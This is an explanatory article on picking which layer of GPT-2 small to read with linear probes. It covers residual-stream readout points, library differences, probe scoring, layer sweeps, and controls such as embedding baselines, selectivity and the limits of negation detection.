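# Choosing which layer of GPT-2 small to probe for a concept

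## GPT-2 small's layers and how a probe reads them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. If the probe can predict from those numbers whether a sentence is positive or negative, or whether a word is a noun, then the activations carry that property in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. A language model computes activations in successive layers, and a probe's score depends on which layer supplies them, so researchers have to choose a layer or train a probe at each one and compare.

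Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models that OpenAI built in 2019. According to Hugging Face's *OpenAI GPT2*, Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and four colleagues designed the models and trained them on about 40 gigabytes of web text with the sole objective of predicting the next word. The small model has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some papers give the count as 117 million because OpenAI's first published counts were wrong, according to the notes to OpenAI's *gpt-2* code.

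GPT-2 small remains a common test model, mostly for practical reasons, although far larger models have long surpassed it. Its weights are public and it runs on an ordinary processor. TransformerLens, Neel Nanda's library for inspecting activations, supports it fully, and the tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* opens with it. Researchers also still try new methods on it first. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports removing LayerNorm, a standard component, from every GPT-2 model, partly to make them easier to analyse. A researcher who probes GPT-2 small can compare the result with years of other findings about the same weights.

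### One sentence through the model

A tokeniser first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 50,257. It cuts "The film was great." into five: "The", " film", " was", " great" and the full stop. The space before a word is part of its token, so a word at the start of a text has a different token from the same word later on. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, the documentation page for a library many researchers use to load the model, gives the example of "Hello", which is token 15,496 without the space and token 18,435 with it. If the concept word comes first in some of a dataset's sentences and later in others, the dataset mixes two tokens for the same word.

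The model looks up each token in a learned table, the token embedding, which has a row of 768 numbers for every token. It then adds the row for the token's position from a second table, which covers the 1,024 positions a text can occupy. At this stage, the vector for " great" depends only on the word itself and its position, fourth in the text, and not on the rest of the sentence.

Twelve blocks follow, numbered 0 to 11. Each has an attention sublayer and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. Each of its twelve heads computes weights for the current and earlier positions, then uses them to take a weighted average of information from those positions. A mask blocks every later position, so the vector for " film" cannot contain the information that the film was great, at any layer. The MLP works on each position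 separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 with a linear step, applies a nonlinear function, and uses a second linear step to project the result back to 768.

Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* shows how the pieces connect. Before each sublayer the model makes a normalised copy of the vector: it subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and then scales and shifts each coordinate by learned amounts. The sublayer works on this copy, and the block adds the sublayer's output to the original. If $x_k$ is the vector that enters block $k$ at some position, and LN stands for layer normalisation, then

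$$a_k = \mathrm{Attn}_k(\mathrm{LN}(x_k)), \qquad m_k = \mathrm{MLP}_k(\mathrm{LN}(x_k + a_k)), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + a_k + m_k .$$

The notation leaves out that $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ also takes in the vectors at earlier positions. Each normalisation has its own learned scale and shift.

After block 11, the model normalises the vector one last time and multiplies it by the same token embedding table it used at the start. (The table has 38.6 million of the model's 124 million parameters; a block has about 7.1 million.) This gives 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. At the position of " was", these are the probabilities for the token that follows "The film was".

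### Thirteen readout points

Writing out the update from the start gives a plain sum:

$$x_k = x_0 + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} (a_j + m_j) .$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A readout point is a place before or after a block where one can read it. The twelve blocks give thirteen points. Point 0 is the embedding sum $x_0$, point 1 is the output of block 0, and so on up to point 12, the output of block 11.

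The sum has a direct consequence for probes. A linear score of $x_k$, with any weight vector $w$, splits into the same parts:

$$w \cdot x_k = w \cdot x_0 + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} (w \cdot a_j + w \cdot m_j) .$$

A probe at point 7 therefore reads the sum of contributions from the embedding and fourteen sublayers. Each block can only add to this sum, so it cannot overwrite what an earlier block wrote. It can add a vector that cancels the earlier contribution, or add so much else that the contribution becomes hard to separate.

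Off-by-one errors are easy to make here. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* describes keeping track of indexes and dimensions as the biggest source of bugs in code that uses the library. Some papers number the blocks 0 to 11 and others 1 to 12, and "layer 8" may mean a block's input or its output. If numbering starts from 0, the input of layer 8 is point 8 and its output is point 9. If it starts from 1, they are points 7 and 8. Two papers that report a peak "at layer 8" may therefore be referring to points two blocks apart, a sixth of the model's depth.

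The libraries also differ at the top of the model. On request, Hugging Face's library returns a list called `hidden_states` with thirteen entries, one for the embeddings and one for each block. In the 2020 version of its source code, the model stores the vector before each block, then applies the final normalisation after block 11 and stores the result as the last entry. Entries 0 to 11 are therefore points 0 to 11, but entry 12 is a normalised version of point 12. According to Hugging Face's current *Model outputs* page, the last entry differs from the separate output `last_hidden_state` for some models, because one of them has gone through normalisation. In the 2020 GPT-2 code the two match and both are normalised, so a match does not show that entry 12 is raw. A safer check, in whatever version is installed, is to capture the output of block 11 directly, apply the final normalisation by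 hand, and see whether entry 12 matches the raw vector or the normalised one.

The TransformerLens function `accumulated_resid` returns all thirteen points, without normalisation unless the user asks for it. The points are labelled `0_pre` to `11_pre`, then `final_post`. Users can also fetch a point by name. For example, `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is the residual stream after block 5, which is point 6, according to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*. In the library's newer interface, this point is named `blocks.5.hook_out`, and the older names work only in a compatibility mode.

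| Readout point | Contents | Entry of `hidden_states` in Hugging Face (2020 code) | Older name in TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | token plus position embedding | 0 | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` |
| 1 | output of block 0 | 1 | `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` |
| 6 | output of block 5 | 6 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` |
| 11 | output of block 10 | 11 | `blocks.10.hook_resid_post` |
| 12 | output of block 11 | absent | `blocks.11.hook_resid_post` |
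| none | point 12 after the final normalisation | 12 | `ln_final.hook_normalized` |

If a sweep uses raw activations at points 0 to 11 but normalised activations at the last point, the last result isn't directly comparable with the others. A jump or dip at the end of the curve may come from the normalisation rather than from block 11.

Even at the same point, the two libraries can return different vectors for the same text. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* lists the defaults that cause this. The library puts a start token before every text, because attention heads often attend to the first position by default and lose information about the token there. "The film was great." then has six positions instead of five, and every vector after the first changes a little. The library also centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so that the 768 numbers in each vector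 average zero. This changes the stored vectors but not the model's predictions, since each normalisation subtracts the mean anyway. Finally, the library moves the learned scale and shift of each normalisation into the next layer, so `ln_final.hook_normalized` doesn't include them by default. A probe trained on vectors from one library should not be used on vectors from the other until the settings match. Loading with `from_pretrained_no_processing` turns off the changes to the weights, and `prepend_bos` controls the start token separately.

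### The probe and its score

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. For a concept that an example either has ($y = 1$) or lacks ($y = 0$), it turns the activation $x$ into a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}} .$$

Here $w$ is a list of 768 weights and $b$ is a single number, the bias. Training chooses both so as to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( y_i \log p(x_i) + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p(x_i)) \bigr) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

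over $n$ labelled examples. The first part punishes confident wrong answers. The second, the L2 penalty, keeps the weights small, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. GPT-2's own parameters stay fixed throughout. For a concept with several values, such as part of speech, each value gets its own weights and bias.

The probe predicts that the concept is present when $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero, so its boundary is a flat surface in the 768-dimensional space and $w$ is perpendicular to it. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, treat $w$ as the direction of the concept if the probe works well.

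A cheaper way to find a direction needs no training at all. Average the activations of the examples with the concept, average those without it, and subtract:

$$d = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad s(x) = d \cdot x .$$

The score $s(x)$ measures how far an example lies along this difference-of-means direction, and a natural threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two averages. If both classes form round clouds of equal spread, $d$ is the best direction that any linear classifier could use. Real activations rarely meet this condition. When some coordinates vary a lot within both classes, logistic regression can reduce their weights in $w$, an adjustment that $d$ doesn't make, but $d$ has no weights to overfit. The method is still used as a baseline. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used it in a test of detectors for harmful responses, and the paper's own detector, a recurrent network,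 beat it on every combination of model and dataset. Because that detector isn't linear, the gap is little evidence of how much logistic regression would have improved on the difference of means.

Accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe labels correctly, is the most common score. It depends on the mix of classes, since a probe that always answers "no" reaches 90% when nine examples in ten are negative. It also depends on the threshold. AUROC avoids both problems. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one:

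$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs with } s(x_{+}) > s(x_{-}) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs of one positive and one negative}} .$$

Suppose two positive examples score 3 and 1, and two negative ones score 2 and 0. The positive example scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. If every score rises by 10, accuracy at the old threshold falls to 50%, but the AUROC stays at 0.75. Accuracy can therefore dip even when the concept is as easy to separate as before, because the threshold is off.

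### A layer sweep, step by step

A layer sweep trains and tests one probe at every readout point on the same data, and plotting the score at each point gives the depth profile. In *GPT-2 small*, a set of course slides, Riemenschneider (2024) ran sweeps on the first 1,000 sentences (25,533 words) of the English Web Treebank, a collection of web text with grammatical labels. Riemenschneider held out a random 20% for testing and fitted a logistic regression at each point from 0 to 12. In one sweep, the probes were trained to distinguish grammatical subjects from all other words, and in another, to identify every word's grammatical relation. Because subjects are a minority, the score was macro-averaged F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight. Each sweep also included a random baseline.

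Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, teaching material from an interpretability research group, recommends starting with labelled examples that have balanced classes and controlling for anything that varies with the concept. If most of the past-tense sentences in a dataset are also negative, a probe for tense may learn sentiment. In a sweep across layers, this can change the shape of the accuracy curve as well as raise it. Tense and sentiment may become readable at different layers, and the curve will then follow whichever is easier to read at each layer.

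In 768 dimensions, a linear probe with a bias can separate up to 769 examples under any labelling, unless the examples happen to be specially aligned. With 500 sentences, training accuracy can therefore reach 100% at nearly every point in the network, even with random labels, and the resulting flat curve doesn't show where the concept is best represented. Only accuracy on examples outside the training set is a usable score. Training a probe on random labels also provides a control, since it shows how much the probe can memorise.

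Bau Lab suggests using 80% of the examples for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings) and 10% for the final test. Under a random split, "great" appears in both training and test sentences, and a probe at point 0 can do well by memorizing which words were positive. If the examples are split by word, so that no concept word occurs on both sides, the probe has to rely on something the words share. This should lower the left end of the curve most, where the probe has little but the word to go on. Sentences made from templates, such as "The film was ..." with different endings, raise a similar problem. Holding out whole templates tests whether the probe has learned the concept or the wording around it.

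One forward pass through the model, with dropout (the random deletion of activations during training) switched off, yields the vectors for all thirteen points. For Riemenschneider's 25,533 words, at one vector per word and four bytes per number, they fill about a gigabyte. But a sentence has a vector at every token, and the probe needs one per example. Of all the choices in a sweep, this one probably has the largest effect on the curve's shape, for reasons that follow from the architecture:

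- **The last token.** In "The film was great." this is the full stop. At point 0 its vector holds only the full stop and its position, so a sentiment probe can do no better than chance, unless positive sentences tend to be longer and the position gives them away. The score can rise only as attention carries information over from the earlier words.
- **The concept word.** The vector at " great" identifies the word from point 0 on. The curve can start high, and later blocks have less to add.
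- **The average over all tokens.** At point 0 this amounts to a count of the words in the sentence without their order. It too can start high, though in a long text one telling word has little weight in the average.

Hugging Face advises padding short texts on the right because GPT-2 uses absolute position embeddings. The last position is then often padding, so the probe needs to read the last real token. When the tokeniser splits a word into pieces, the researcher must choose one piece or average them. The last piece is the safer single choice because GPT-2's causal mask prevents earlier pieces from attending to later ones.

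Standardisation makes results at different points easier to compare. For each of the 768 coordinates, it subtracts the mean over the training examples and divides by the standard deviation, separately at each point. Without it, the same $\lambda$ restrains the probe less at points with longer vectors. If the vectors at one point are $c$ times as long as at another and otherwise the same, weights $1/c$ as large give the same predictions, and the L2 penalty shrinks to $1/c^2$ of its size at the other point. Part of the curve's shape then reflects vector length. The difference-of-means score has a similar problem, since a few coordinates with large values can dominate the dot product. Standardisation does not correct for a normalised last entry, because it rescales each coordinate by one fixed amount, whereas layer normalisation divides each example by that example's own standard deviation.

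The last setting is the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$. If the penalty is too weak and there are few examples, the probe fits noise and the curve becomes jagged. Too strong a penalty can hide a concept that shows up only in small differences, and the curve drops first at the points where those differences are smallest. Choosing $\lambda$ separately at each point, using the validation examples, gives the probe its best chance of finding the concept there, but makes the curve slightly noisier than using one fixed value for all points.

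The last step is to fit all thirteen probes on the same examples and split, then plot their scores with a line at chance level. Repeating the sweep over several splits shows how much the scores vary with the choice of split. With 200 test examples, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a one-point lead over the neighbouring layer is weak evidence that a layer is better. The highest of thirteen noisy scores also tends to overestimate that layer's true accuracy.

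### Where the method came from

The practice goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear probes at successive layers of image classifiers to predict an image's category. Konz and colleagues recount that accuracy rose steadily with depth. The basic procedure has changed little since. In 2026 Garg and colleagues still used cross-validated probe accuracy to choose which layer to read in each of three models of about 8 billion parameters, and they chose layers 20, 14 and 34.

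The steady rise in accuracy does not hold for every concept. When Konz and colleagues probed an image classifier, accuracy for "snake" rose all the way to the last layers, but accuracy for a visual texture, a border between fine and coarse detail, peaked in the middle layers and fell off towards both ends. The texture result rests on only 20 validation images, though the researchers averaged it over five separately trained networks, and it fits earlier work that found neurons for this texture in the middle layers of another network. They suggest that snakes kept getting easier to separate because they were among the categories the classifier had to output, while the texture was only an intermediate step. GPT-2 small outputs a next token, not a sentiment or part of speech, so probe accuracy for either may not rise steadily to point 12.

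## Early layers and what the words alone reveal

Some depth profiles start at their maximum, with the probe scoring close to 100% at point 0, before any block has run. The vector there is only the token embedding plus the position embedding, $x_0 = e + p$. A linear probe gives the token a score of $w \cdot e + w \cdot p + b$, which is one fixed number for each word in the vocabulary plus one for each position. If the words alone reveal the concept, these numbers are enough to detect it.

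Splitting the examples by word often barely lowers the score, because similar words have similar embeddings. Since GPT-2 reuses its embedding table at the output, two words that fit the same gaps in the same texts need high scores from the same final vectors, and training tends to move their rows closer together. A probe that has learned a high score for "wonderful" will then give "glorious" a similar one without ever having seen it:

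$$w \cdot e_{\text{glorious}} = w \cdot e_{\text{wonderful}} + w \cdot (e_{\text{glorious}} - e_{\text{wonderful}}) ,$$

where the last term is small. "Terrible" fits many of the same gaps as "wonderful", so their rows may not be far apart either. But the probe needs only one direction, out of 768 dimensions, along which positive words differ from negative ones.

The effect is probably weaker for words that the tokeniser cuts into pieces. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) completed analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to ..." by adding and subtracting embeddings, then ranked the vocabulary by similarity to the result. In every model they compared, the expected word ranked higher with whole-word vectors than with averages of the vectors for a word's pieces.

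### Sentiment with and without "not"

A perfect probe score can be misleading, as a blog post on another model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, shows. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained a probe at each of the model's 27 readout points, the embedding and the outputs of 26 layers. Each probe used activations averaged over all tokens in the prompt.

The first task was plain sentiment. Leung put positive and negative adjectives into fixed templates, with 144 prompts for training and 48 for testing, and kept the test adjectives out of the training set. Accuracy was 1.000 at the embedding and stayed there through almost the whole model, slipping to between 0.96 and 0.98 in the deepest layers. On 48 prompts that is one or two mistakes. The best layer in this sweep is layer 0, which is a fact about adjectives and their embeddings. It gives no hint of where the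 model works out what a whole sentence expresses. (GPT-2 small also has a sentiment direction in its early layers.)

For the second task, Leung made the label depend on two words together. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" were positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" were negative. Each adjective appeared under both labels, and so did "not". With 192 training prompts and 64 test prompts, the probe's accuracy at the embedding was 0.500, which is chance. At layers 1 to 7 it was 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98. It reached 1.000 at layer 8 and stayed there.

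With 64 prompts, the standard error near chance is about 6 points, so the dip at layer 3 means little and the first three values are only weak evidence of any rise. The climb from layer 4 onwards is far too large to be noise. Leung counts the embedding as layer 0, so layer 8 is readout point 8 of 26, a little under a third of the way through the model. One small experiment on Gemma gives little reason to expect the same relative depth in GPT-2 small. Leung also does not claim that the model computes negation at layer 8, since the probe shows only at which layer the combined label becomes readable in the average over tokens.

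### Why the embedding cannot solve the negation task

A linear probe on summed word vectors must fail at this task, whatever its weights. Take the sentences "The film was good", "The film was not good", "The film was terrible" and "The film was not terrible". Let $g$, $t$ and $n$ be the vectors for "good", "terrible" and "not", and let $r$ be the sum of the vectors for the other words. Add the probe's scores for the two positive sentences, then do the same for the two negative ones:

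$$\underbrace{w \cdot (r + g) + b}_{\text{good}} + \underbrace{w \cdot (r + n + t) + b}_{\text{not terrible}} \;=\; \underbrace{w \cdot (r + n + g) + b}_{\text{not good}} + \underbrace{w \cdot (r + t) + b}_{\text{terrible}} .$$

Both sides equal $w \cdot (2r + g + t + n) + 2b$. To classify all four sentences correctly, the probe would have to score both positive sentences above zero, making the left side positive, and both negative sentences below zero, making the right side negative. Since the sides are equal, the probe must misclassify at least one sentence, and its accuracy on the four cannot exceed 75%.

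GPT-2's position vectors don't help the probe. As long as both adjectives are single tokens, each side of the equation contains one sentence with "not" and one without, so both sides have the same positions.

Logistic regression doesn't even reach 75% here. When all its weights are zero, it gives every sentence a probability of 50%, and the slope of its loss is proportional to the difference between the summed vectors of the two classes, which is zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights minimize it, and training can't lower it further.

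Leung's probes take averages as input, and an extra "not" changes the divisor, so the two sides no longer match exactly, but a slightly different argument covers this case. Replacing "terrible" with "good" changes the score by $w \cdot (g - t)/N$ in a plain sentence of $N$ tokens and by $w \cdot (g - t)/(N+1)$ in the negated sentence. These changes have the same sign, but to match the labels, the score would have to rise in the plain sentence and fall in the negated one.

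### Controls for what the words give away

Leung was able to choose a label that no single word reveals, but this is impossible for many concepts. Part of speech, for example, depends heavily on the word. For such concepts, researchers need to measure how much of a probe's score comes from the vocabulary.

The easiest control to run is the embedding baseline. It subtracts the score of a probe on the embeddings from the score at each later point, which rules out the explanation that the words alone explain the score, provided the baseline contains those words. For a probe that reads the last token of "The film was great.", point 0 holds only a full stop, so the baseline is easy to beat. Attention could carry the vector for " great" to the full stop in a single block, and the score would jump even though the model had not combined any words. For such a probe, the average embedding of the whole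 sentence is a fairer baseline.

Subtracting the embedding's score from the layer's can also hide information that the layer adds. A layer that held only the parts of speech of ambiguous words, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, would score below the embedding because most words are unambiguous. The subtraction would then give a negative number. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) solved this in *Conditional probing* by giving one probe the embedding and the layer's vector side by side (1,536 numbers for GPT-2 small) and another probe the embedding and a row of zeros. The difference between the two scores measures what the layer adds.

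The experiments used RoBERTa-base, which has twelve layers like GPT-2 small but reads text in both directions. With plain subtraction, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers. With the new method, the part-of-speech information missing from the embedding lasted much deeper, and only the part already in the embedding faded. The correction did not change the trend for sentiment. A part-of-speech curve that falls with depth may therefore mean only that the word's identity is becoming harder to recover from the layer's activations.

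Random labels address a different worry, that the probe has simply memorised which words carry which label. In the control task that Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed, every word in the vocabulary gets a part-of-speech tag at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. The only way to do well is to recognise the word and remember its tag. They defined selectivity as

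$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels} .$$

On the first layer of ELMo, an older recurrent language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added just 0.1 points on real tags but made the probe far better at memorising, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

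Choosing a layer by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the choice. In the same experiments, the linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

The effect of the control depends on how the random labels are assigned. Leung shuffled labels across examples instead of assigning one to each word. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.5 on a balanced test, which makes selectivity little more than accuracy minus chance. In the plain sentiment task selectivity peaked at 0.73, so the control probe scored at most 0.27. A single shuffle can produce a score that low by chance when test prompts share words and templates, and averaging over many shuffles should bring the control score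 closer to 0.5. Assigning a random label to each word causes a similar problem if no word occurs in both training and test sentences, because what the probe learns about one word's label doesn't apply to another's. In both cases selectivity is high even if the probe reads only embeddings, because selectivity measures memorisation and doesn't account for similar words, such as "glorious" and "wonderful", having nearby embeddings.

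*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the control task itself as too unlike language, since "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and a pure memoriser solves it best. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. Its low selectivity made it look like the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the model's vectors contain nothing useful for the control task. The vectors do encode the word's identity, which helps with that task, so a high control score may come from the layer as much as from the probe. Researchers still use selectivity regularly, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a check on whether high accuracy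 reflects the model or the classifier.

Probing a model with random weights tests whether training matters at all. The model has the same architecture as the trained one and receives the same text, so a probe's score on its vectors comes from the words, their order and the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced the layers above them with untrained ones. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this model and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer, so by accuracy alone, training those layers added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained layers and 31.4 on the trained one, because the probe could identify words more easily from the untrained layers.

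To make a baseline for GPT-2 small, a researcher can randomise all the weights, or keep the trained embedding table and randomise only the blocks. In a fully random model, "glorious" is no closer to "wonderful" than to any other word, so the difference between it and the trained model includes everything that training put into the embeddings. If both models have the trained table, the difference shows what the blocks have learned.

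### Word identity and inflection in GPT-2 small

These controls all treat the word as something a probe might exploit, so it matters in which layers of GPT-2 small a probe can still read the word. Li and Subramani measured this in 25 models, from BERT Base to Llama 3.1 8B, including GPT-2 small. They trained probes to predict the lexeme (the base form, such as "walk" for "walked") and the inflection (such as past tense or plural) of every noun, verb and adjective in an English corpus. When a word had several tokens, they probed the last one. They used a linear probe and a small MLP, which can also find information that no weighted sum picks out.

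| GPT-2 small, relative depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexeme, linear probe | 0.840 | 0.737 | 0.671 | 0.618 | 0.530 |
| Lexeme, MLP probe | 0.830 | 0.843 | 0.817 | 0.705 | 0.075 |
| Inflection, linear probe | 0.939 | 0.948 | 0.971 | 0.956 | 0.909 |
| Inflection, selectivity of the linear probe | 0.347 | 0.576 | 0.541 | 0.558 | 0.547 |

If 0% is the embedding and 100% is the end of the model, the columns correspond to points 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. The linear probe's accuracy on the lexeme is highest at the start and falls 31 points by the end. Its accuracy on inflection stays above 90% throughout and peaks halfway.

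The MLP is no better than the linear probe on lexemes at the start, but it leads by almost 15 points at the halfway point. Much of the word's identity is therefore still there, in a form that a linear probe recovers less well. At the last point the MLP drops to 7.5%. The linear probe still gets 53% from the same vectors, so the information is still present and the MLP's training probably failed.

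Li and Subramani interpret this more cautiously. Across their models, lexeme selectivity is low, and lower for MLPs than for linear probes, so they attribute part of the MLP's extra accuracy to memorisation. But selectivity is a poor guide for this concept. The control task gives every word form a random label, and a probe has to identify the word to predict either the lexeme or the random label. A probe on a layer that encodes words clearly should therefore score similarly on both tasks. Li and Subramani also note that there are far more lexemes than inflections and that rare words cause most of the errors, so some of the difference between the two curves may come from task difficulty.

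For inflection, the control is more informative. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the score on random labels, which is 59% at the start of GPT-2 small and 37% a quarter of the way in. Accuracy on the real labels rises only from 93.9% to 94.8% between those points. As in ELMo, two layers with similar accuracy differ greatly in how much a probe could have memorised. A researcher who wants a probe to detect inflection rather than memorise inflected words therefore has good reason to skip the embedding.

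Larger models lose less of the word. In Llama 3 8B the linear probe's lexeme accuracy falls only from 0.864 to 0.749.

### Position

Many newer models lack GPT-2's table of position vectors. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) explains that models with rotary embeddings, such as the Pythia family, introduce position only when attention compares two tokens, although their residual streams still end up carrying some positional information.

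The online note *gpt2 positional encs* gives numerical evidence that GPT-2's position vectors occupy a few dimensions, roughly at right angles to the token embeddings. A linear probe can therefore read position with little interference from the vocabulary. Block 0 can pass the position signal on. When a head in that block attends to a word, it takes in a vector computed only from the word's embedding and position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that, for a given word, this vector therefore varies only with position. The head's total output still depends on the surrounding words, because it mixes the vectors of all the tokens it attends to.

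A word's position can reveal a concept. In a fixed template, "not" moves the adjective one place to the right, so "good" is the fourth word in "The film was good" and the fifth in "The film was not good". A linear probe on the adjective's vector at point 0 still cannot solve the negation task, because the word and position embeddings are only added together and the proof still applies. But the MLP in block 0 is nonlinear and could combine the adjective with its position to produce the right label, even if attention carried no information from "not" to the adjective. Anyone who repeats Leung's experiment on GPT-2 small could avoid this by comparing "not good" with "very good", which keeps the adjective in the same place.

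The model may also build on position. In the student report *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*, Baldwin and Newkirk tested whether GPT-2 small represents a word's position counted in words rather than tokens. On strings of ten random words after a fixed opening, a linear probe identified the correct position about 75% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy peaked at layers 3 and 4 and then gradually declined. The probe almost always identified the first word's position correctly, but it did so for the ninth word only 41% of the time.

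Token position is an obvious confound, as the two students point out, because later words are also later tokens. Their sweep starts after the first block, so it has no embedding baseline to show how well a probe would do from the position table alone. They also probed ordinary text, with words sorted into ten groups by their place in the sentence. The probe reached 63% on the Brown corpus and 45% on presidential speeches, while a probe on a randomly initialised model stayed at about 10%. The trained model therefore probably tracks something about sentence position, but this is weaker evidence that it represents word order separately from token order.

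A control task can test whether a probe relies on position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a vector from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control gives all vectors at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so position can't help tell them apart. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In a sweep of GPT-2 small where positive sentences run longer than negative ones, the same shuffle within each position would show whether the probe uses more than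 length.

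## Middle layers and how context becomes readable

A block in GPT-2 small computes its output from only the vectors it receives and its own fixed weights, without separate access to the text. Yet probe accuracy often rises from one readout point to the next, which makes it look as if the block added information about the concept.

For the text as a whole, this is impossible. Let $X_k$ be all the vectors at point $k$, one for each token, and let $T$ be the label. Their mutual information is

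$$I(T; X_k) = H(T) - H(T \mid X_k) ,$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and $H(T \mid X_k)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the vectors. Each block turns $X_k$ into $X_{k+1}$ by a fixed rule. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

$$I(T; \text{text}) \ge I(T; X_0) \ge I(T; X_1) \ge \dots \ge I(T; X_{12}) .$$

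Processing can lose information but never create it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that if no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector, one could in principle recover the text from the vectors, so no information is lost and every $\ge$ becomes an equals sign. The paper considers this assumption mild because an exact coincidence in a continuous space is infinitesimally unlikely, though this ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The argument is made for BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, but the paper notes that the result isn't specific to BERT.

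However, a probe usually reads one vector, and the information in one vector can grow. For example, block 0 makes the vector for " great" in "The film was great." depend on the earlier words too. If vectors are unique, the vector at point 1 already identifies the whole text up to " great", so in the strict sense later blocks add no information. Yet actual probes can keep improving for several layers, as Leung's negation probe on Gemma did.

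Most of the rise must therefore come from information becoming easier to extract. The paper calls for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but does not attempt one. It also used a multi-layer probe on multilingual BERT to estimate how many more bits about part of speech the contextual vectors contain than plain word embeddings do. The estimate was negative in six of eleven languages (−0.13 bits for Turkish), although the true difference cannot be negative because the contextual vectors also determine the word. The paper attributes the negative estimates to limited training data. If even a nonlinear probe misses information that is certainly there, a linear probe's low score at an early layer is weak evidence that the information is absent.

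### Two ways a score can rise

GPT-2's causal mask limits attention to the current and earlier positions. In "greed can blind love", the vector for "love" can draw on the three earlier words, which suggest that it is a noun. In "love is blind", the word comes first, so no layer of GPT-2 can use the context to decide between noun and verb. BERT can, because its attention also covers the words that follow. A part-of-speech curve from BERT may therefore keep rising at layers where GPT-2's has reached its ceiling.

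The MLP can change the form of information that is already at the position. Negation, which defeats a linear probe on summed word vectors, is a good example. Suppose that attention has copied "not" to the adjective's position, so that the vector there contains two readable numbers: $g$, which is 1 for "good" and 0 for "terrible", and $n$, which is 1 after "not" and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of $g$ and $n$ separates positive phrases from negative ones. But a single MLP neuron that computes $h = \max(0,\, g + n - 1)$ is active only for "not good", and once the MLP has added $h$ to the residual stream, a linear probe can use it:

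| Phrase | $g$ | $n$ | $h$ | Probe score $g + n - 2h - \tfrac{1}{2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0 | 0 | +½ |
| not terrible | 0 | 1 | 0 | +½ |
| not good | 1 | 1 | 1 | −½ |
| terrible | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |

All four phrases now fall on the correct side of zero, although $h$ adds no information to $g$ and $n$. GPT-2's nonlinearity is a smooth curve rather than this sharp bend, and the model may handle negation in some other way. But its nonlinearity can likewise make information that is already present readable by a linear probe.

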